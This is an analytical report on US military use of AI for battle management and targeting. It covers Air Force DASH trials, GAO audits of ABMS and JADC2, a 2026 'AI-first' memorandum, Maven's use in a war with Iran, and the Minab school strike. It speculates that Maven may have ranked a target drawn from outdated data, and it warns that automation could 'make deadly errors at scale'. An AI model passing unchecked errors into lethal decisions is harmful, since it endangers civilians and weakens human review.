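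For DASH 2, developers watched the crews at work, then had two weeks to build software that matched weapons and aircraft to targets. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team in charge, gave the times and the number of options in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A Department of War release reported on accuracy. DASH 3 required whole courses of action, such as how to protect a drifting Navy ship or move aircraft from a damaged base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, gives the figures for DASH 3.

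| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a course of action |
| Time, people alone | 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time, AI | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Options | 3 from people, 10 from AI | More from AI |
| Usable options | AI "on par" with people; 70% for one tool | 48% for people, 97% for the best tool |

The speed gain leaves time for careful checking. An officer who spent ten minutes reviewing a plan generated in one minute during DASH 3 would still finish eight minutes before the human crew.

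Claude said the DASH 2 options "weren't necessarily completely viable." He gave the example of a tool that picks a weapon with an infrared seeker without allowing for clouds that would blind the seeker. He blamed the short development time in part, and expected later versions to take such things into account. For now, he wanted a person to confirm that each plan would work.

Software can generate more options than a commander has time to review. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander who looked at each for ten seconds would need 50 minutes to review the 300 options for one target. Most of that output is useless unless the software also ranks the options well.

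In DASH 3, the best tool was faster than the crews and also right about twice as often. This is the best public evidence from these years that AI can improve the quality of military plans as well as the speed of planning. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To let the companies take part, the Air Force used unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data the crews normally used. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people, unlike the software, tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the winning tool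 had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and reworked the written guidance so that its software could read them.

Comparing 97% with 48% sets the best tool's score against typical human performance. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The DASH 3 simulation also did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example. Staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand, so the high score does not show that developers had solved the problem of weather.

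Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (confident but false output) during the experiment. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was skeptical at first but came to regard some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. He also said that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps in his team's model for producing an executable plan. The other 12 steps limit how much the whole process can speed up, as in the hypothetical one-hour cycle discussed earlier.

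### Criticism from inside government

Frank Kendall became Secretary of the Air Force in July 2021. Two months later, he said in a speech that ABMS had not focused enough on "specific measureable improvements in operational outcomes," according to Pope's *Kendall presents unsparing blueprint for confronting China and other threats*. He opposed experiments that left users with "unmaintainable token prototypes" and did not lead to something the Air Force could buy. In January 2022, he said the service could not rely solely on "cute" experiments, according to FCW's *Air Force secretary talks acquisitions, JADC2* (2022).

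In the U.S. Air Force's *Kendall Outlines ‘Operational Imperatives,’ Choices During Think Tank Appearance*, Kendall agreed with the idea behind ABMS, that connecting sensors to better command systems would allow faster decisions. He called an integrated network "the right general direction," but wanted the Air Force to work out where spending would help most. Kurilla had applied much the same standard to Maven, which may help explain why that project got further.

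GAO's *Battle Management* (2023) found that the Air Force had allocated nearly $600 million to ABMS without delivering any new capability, partly because it kept changing its plans and was on its third management structure since 2018. The Defense Department had not decided which existing systems belonged to JADC2 or estimated JADC2's cost. A House committee told the department to supply an inventory of projects with costs, schedules and performance measures.

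The Air Force's new program chief responded that earlier work had laid the foundations and that users would start receiving air-defense software in late 2023. Officials in four JADC2 working groups complained that the team coordinating the effort could not make the services follow its recommendations. The team's chair replied that he could take disputes to the department's senior leaders and that his bigger problem was a shortage of staff.

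Two years later GAO found that the experiments had improved but that the department still had no way to judge the overall effort. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to CJADC2. The coordinating team said in its briefings that CJADC2 was neither a program with set costs and schedules nor a concept with a single defined end state. This lets the services adapt as technology changes, but without an agreed goal nobody can measure their progress. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that the original aim of connecting every sensor to every shooter now seemed unrealistic.

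GAO also found obstacles that better AI would not remove. Analysts still did "swivel chair" work, reading data from one system and typing it into another. Secrecy rules kept useful data from allies, and the United States could not put Australia and Japan on the same network unless those two countries had agreed to share data with each other. Some officials worried about depending on a single software supplier. Units that ran successful experiments often failed to pass on what they had learned, so other units risked solving the same problems again.

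The department accepted GAO's recommendations to share lessons and address these obstacles. It only partly accepted the recommendation for a framework to guide spending and track progress, arguing that an existing process for managing related programs together would serve that purpose once it matured. GAO agreed that the process could largely do so if it included clear guidance and a way to measure progress.

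Criticism continued through 2025. In July the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reported progress on sharing information with allies, but found that the Air Force had not clearly defined the standards its system for connecting partner networks had to meet to be fully operational. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Big IT Programs Need ‘Course Correction,’ General Says*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command and control programs, acknowledged a record of "too much talk and not enough action." The Air Force was asking for more than $1 billion for ABMS in fiscal 2026, almost double its previous request.

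### The bottlenecks that remain

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined what slows a force down besides targeting. Their main example is the air tasking cycle, through which planners assign aircraft to targets chosen in advance. The cycle takes 72 hours, as it has since the Vietnam War. Planners spend the first 12 hours setting objectives and the next 24 drawing up a list of targets. Matching weapons and aircraft to those targets takes 30 hours, partly overlapping with the work on the list. Writing the orders takes another six hours, and the orders go out 12 hours before the day's flights begin.

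One of the CSET researchers saw the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders can divert a few waiting aircraft to urgent targets, but the system makes it hard to strike dozens of targets a day or two earlier than planned.

Saving 16 minutes on one target, as in DASH 2, barely affects a three-day cycle, but a cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. If a crew took 16 minutes to match each of 200 targets, the matching alone would take 53 hours of crew time, so a reliable tool could save many hours. Planners would still have to arrange crews, refueling, escorts and radio frequencies, which all depend on one another.

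The CSET researchers think AI could help with much of this, but they found that getting the data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data a planning tool would need exists only in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. Planners have recently built even the target list in Excel and PowerPoint, and headquarters struggle to keep their versions consistent. An outdated version can lead to a strike on civilians or friendly troops, so shared data could make decisions better as well as faster. These benefits are forecasts, because the full planning systems the researchers propose do not yet exist.

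Faster targeting worsens the problem of ammunition supply. If the XVIII Airborne Corps did process 5,000 targets a day and fired a single round at one in ten of them, it would use 500 rounds a day, about nine times the number of targets it handled daily in the operation GAO described. Artillery units report their stocks and expected needs up to 72 hours ahead, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff arrange deliveries by voice, email and chat. The CSET researchers suggest adding data on stocks, trucks and safe routes to Maven, so that it could keep a draft resupply order ready for a commander to approve. This would help the Army get its existing shells to the guns that need them, but would not increase the overall supply.

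## The AI-first strategy and the Iran war, 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the Defense Department's leaders and commanders a six-page memorandum setting out a new AI strategy. Seven weeks later the United States went to war with Iran, and American forces used Maven throughout a large air campaign.

### "Speed wins"

In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force. Staff were to rebuild each process the way they would have designed it if current AI had existed at the time, instead of just adding AI to the existing process.

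He named seven projects to set the pace. The one closest to decision advantage, Agent Network, is building AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." These agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Their planned uses range from the slow planning cycle that the CSET researchers described to the last minutes before a strike. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month and had six months to give users a first version.

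The memorandum's first working principle is "Speed wins." Hegseth reasoned that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so the department must "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables." He told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law, and his list of possible "blockers" includes testing and certification. The 30-day limit is shorter than even the fast schedule of the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the soldiers improving Maven tested changes every 90 days.

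The memorandum does not use the term "decision advantage," although the CDAO's website still did that spring. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure "operational cycle-time" but did not define it. It might mean how long a force takes to complete a decision cycle. Nearly all his deadlines concern adoption speed. He refers to the enemy mainly in calling for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt," which is Boyd's idea applied to software releases. At the launch, Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Michael promised to match the pace of the American AI industry rather than that of an opposing army.

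Hegseth required measurements, which the 2023 strategy had put off. The CDAO has to track each system's usage and "mission impact," and the results will largely determine which systems get money. Usage is much easier to measure than impact, so a popular tool could win funding without improving decisions. None of the measures he named is an error rate, though "mission impact" could include one.

The memorandum's most disputable claim is Hegseth's judgment that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" for getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Hegseth may have meant that, or only agreement among offices, and he gave no estimate of either risk. His view is defensible, since a force that waits for perfect tools may face an enemy who has adequate ones, and users find faults that testers miss. But he applied the same rule to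 office chatbots, where a bad answer wastes a few minutes, and to kill chains, where it can cause deaths.

### Thirteen thousand targets

Operation Epic Fury, the American part of the campaign, began on February 28. Officials reported that American forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, who headed the CDAO, later said that Maven had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which he called "using AI at scale" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The average was about 340 targets a day.

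The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the uses he had described at a Palantir conference on March 12, which ranged from combining intelligence to proposing how to carry out each strike. The XVIII Airborne Corps had practiced much the same uses.

Accounts differ on what Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, did. The Decoder relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarized documents while Maven itself could suggest and rank targets. Both accounts could be true if the software drew its suggestions from lists that people had already compiled.

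Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. The Air Force's DASH 2 trial makes this believable, since software there did in seconds what took crews many minutes. But Cooper was describing how long individual tasks take, and a strike also requires approval, fuel, an available aircraft and a flight to the target.

The totals also don't show how much AI contributed. The number of targets a force can strike depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles it has and how long its planners have prepared. Central Command had been compiling targets in Iran for decades, by Albergotti's account, so much of the work behind the first day's strikes came before Maven. Measuring AI's share would require a comparable campaign without it. Measuring decision advantage would also require knowing roughly how fast Iranian commanders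 made and carried out decisions. The totals also give equal weight to missile launchers, empty sheds and targets chosen by mistake.

### What the strikes achieved

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many of its top officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Killing an enemy's leaders is probably one of the most direct ways to disrupt its decisions. Yet the war did not end early, which suggests that better and faster decisions are not enough to settle a war.

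The war has not ended. The US and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, after thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Hussain (2026), in *No victory, no defeat*, reported that many analysts expected the agreement to collapse. It expired on August 17 without a permanent deal, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). According to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026), ten days later Iran's nuclear program was still unresolved, Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and the war was running down American military stocks. Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) reported that talks had frozen by mid-November.

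The two sides still exchange strikes, but far less intensely than in the first weeks. The United States is blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or diverted 163 commercial ships by December 3, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Iran claimed the same day that another tanker had hit a mine in the strait. President Trump called the blockade the best in naval history and said the United States could end the war "very quickly."

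Trump may be right that the blockade will eventually force a settlement, but it would do so through many months of economic pressure, which has little to do with choosing targets in seconds. Iran's main source of leverage is equally slow, since mines work even if the people who laid them make decisions more slowly than Central Command. This doesn't show that Maven failed at its own job, and without it the campaign might have cost more or achieved less. But the war so far is evidence against the claim that faster decisions are enough to win.

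In September, Stanley himself said that the department had underestimated how long wars would last. He asked whether its supply chains could support a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days "over months, years," and called that "a challenge." He thought the department was really good at using AI for tactical purposes but not at connecting its supply data, from the factories to the front, to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. The war with Iran was already 206 days old. At the pace of the first 38 days, a 180-day campaign would cover more than 61,000 targets, each needing at least one munition. Better data might prompt the department to order missiles earlier, but factories would still need time to build them.

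### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that a United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Shalev adds that the missile was a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in this war.

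The error began years earlier:

- *Up to 2016.* The site was originally part of a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. Satellite images show that someone fenced the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016, as The New York Times (2026) found.
- *2019.* An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them. The people choosing targets never saw it, and the systems involved did not exchange data, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes.
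- *Before the strike.* Central Command probably had the base on a list of "deliberate" targets, which it selects in advance and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally look again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who did not compare old satellite photographs with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry.

CNN reported in July that military personnel had also ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Σγούρδου (2026) of HuffPost Greece.

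American officials have nearly accepted responsibility for the attack. In May Cooper told a House committee that it "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In a July Associated Press article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school. That month CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers also demanded the findings of the military's main investigation that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

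In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces had failed to "do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective." American officials had not replied to the mission's request for information.

Outdated target data is therefore well established as a cause, but the role of AI is not. Hegseth's office passed questions about it to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation. Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who had gathered and checked the intelligence. They said that the military at the time used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while this base was a fixed target already on the list.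 Their account is plausible, but they gave it less than three weeks after the strike, and it was not an official finding. They also did not know whether anyone had asked for computer-vision software to compare the images.

Maven may still have ranked the site or shown it to a planner. If so, it would have passed along a human mistake, with nothing on the screen to show how old the information was. The department had reason to expect this kind of failure. In its 2023 strategy, it had told offices to ask how often data matched reality, and GAO had warned in 2025 that analysts were still retyping information from one system into another.

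### Human review at speed

Some critics immediately blamed AI for the deaths. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how much the military had relied on it. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Jack Shanahan, a former director of Project Maven, was more measured, but worried that people would rely too heavily on the machines' output, "short-circuiting critical human review."

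Officials answer critics by saying that people make every final decision. Nothing public contradicts this, and Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the kill chain. But the answer is incomplete, because reviewers can catch an error only if they have the relevant information and the time to examine it. The available evidence indicates that people made the decisions about Minab using a false description of the building.

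The time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers, which the military has not disclosed. Suppose they had 24 hours to recheck 1,000 targets. One team working without a break would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams would have almost 29 minutes, long enough to compare two satellite photographs and search for the site online. If software doubles the number of targets and nobody hires more reviewers, the time for each halves. Albergotti worries about this pressure, and adds that automation could at worst "make deadly errors at scale."

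AI could also do some of the checking. A search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters reporting that Albergotti cites, and software can run such a search on every target on a list. It can also flag any building whose surroundings have changed since an analyst last described it. By September Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is a promising use of the time AI saves, if commanders hold any flagged strike until someone has resolved the discrepancy. Central Command has not published error rates from before or after the change, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether it works.

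### Maven's expansion and the Super Intelligence Office

The strike did not slow Maven's spread. About 50,000 people used it in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official. He said at the same event as Stanley that "everybody wants this." By Hegseth's standard of adoption speed, this growth is a clear success. It is weaker evidence of better decisions, since the total includes both officers who plan strikes on Maven all day and those who logged in twice.

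Mazol complained of a shortage of computing power. The department cannot train a model on classified data in ordinary commercial data centers, so it has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program under which contractors would run secure centers owned by the government.

In March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a *program of record* by the end of the fiscal year in September. Such a program has its own place in the budget and a permanent office to manage it, which would give Maven the steady support many earlier experiments lacked. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November the order was still driving investment in Maven, but she did not report that the department had completed the change.

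In September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence," and in November the CDAO, the office in charge of Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not reflect a technical breakthrough or change existing regulations. Stanley, who still runs the office, said its programs and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

The office also redesigned its website, which now names only Stanley and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was directing Maven. An anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, formerly the department's chief experience officer, said that reorganizing is normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." He and others argued that companies, members of Congress and the troops who rely on the software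 need to know who is accountable for it.
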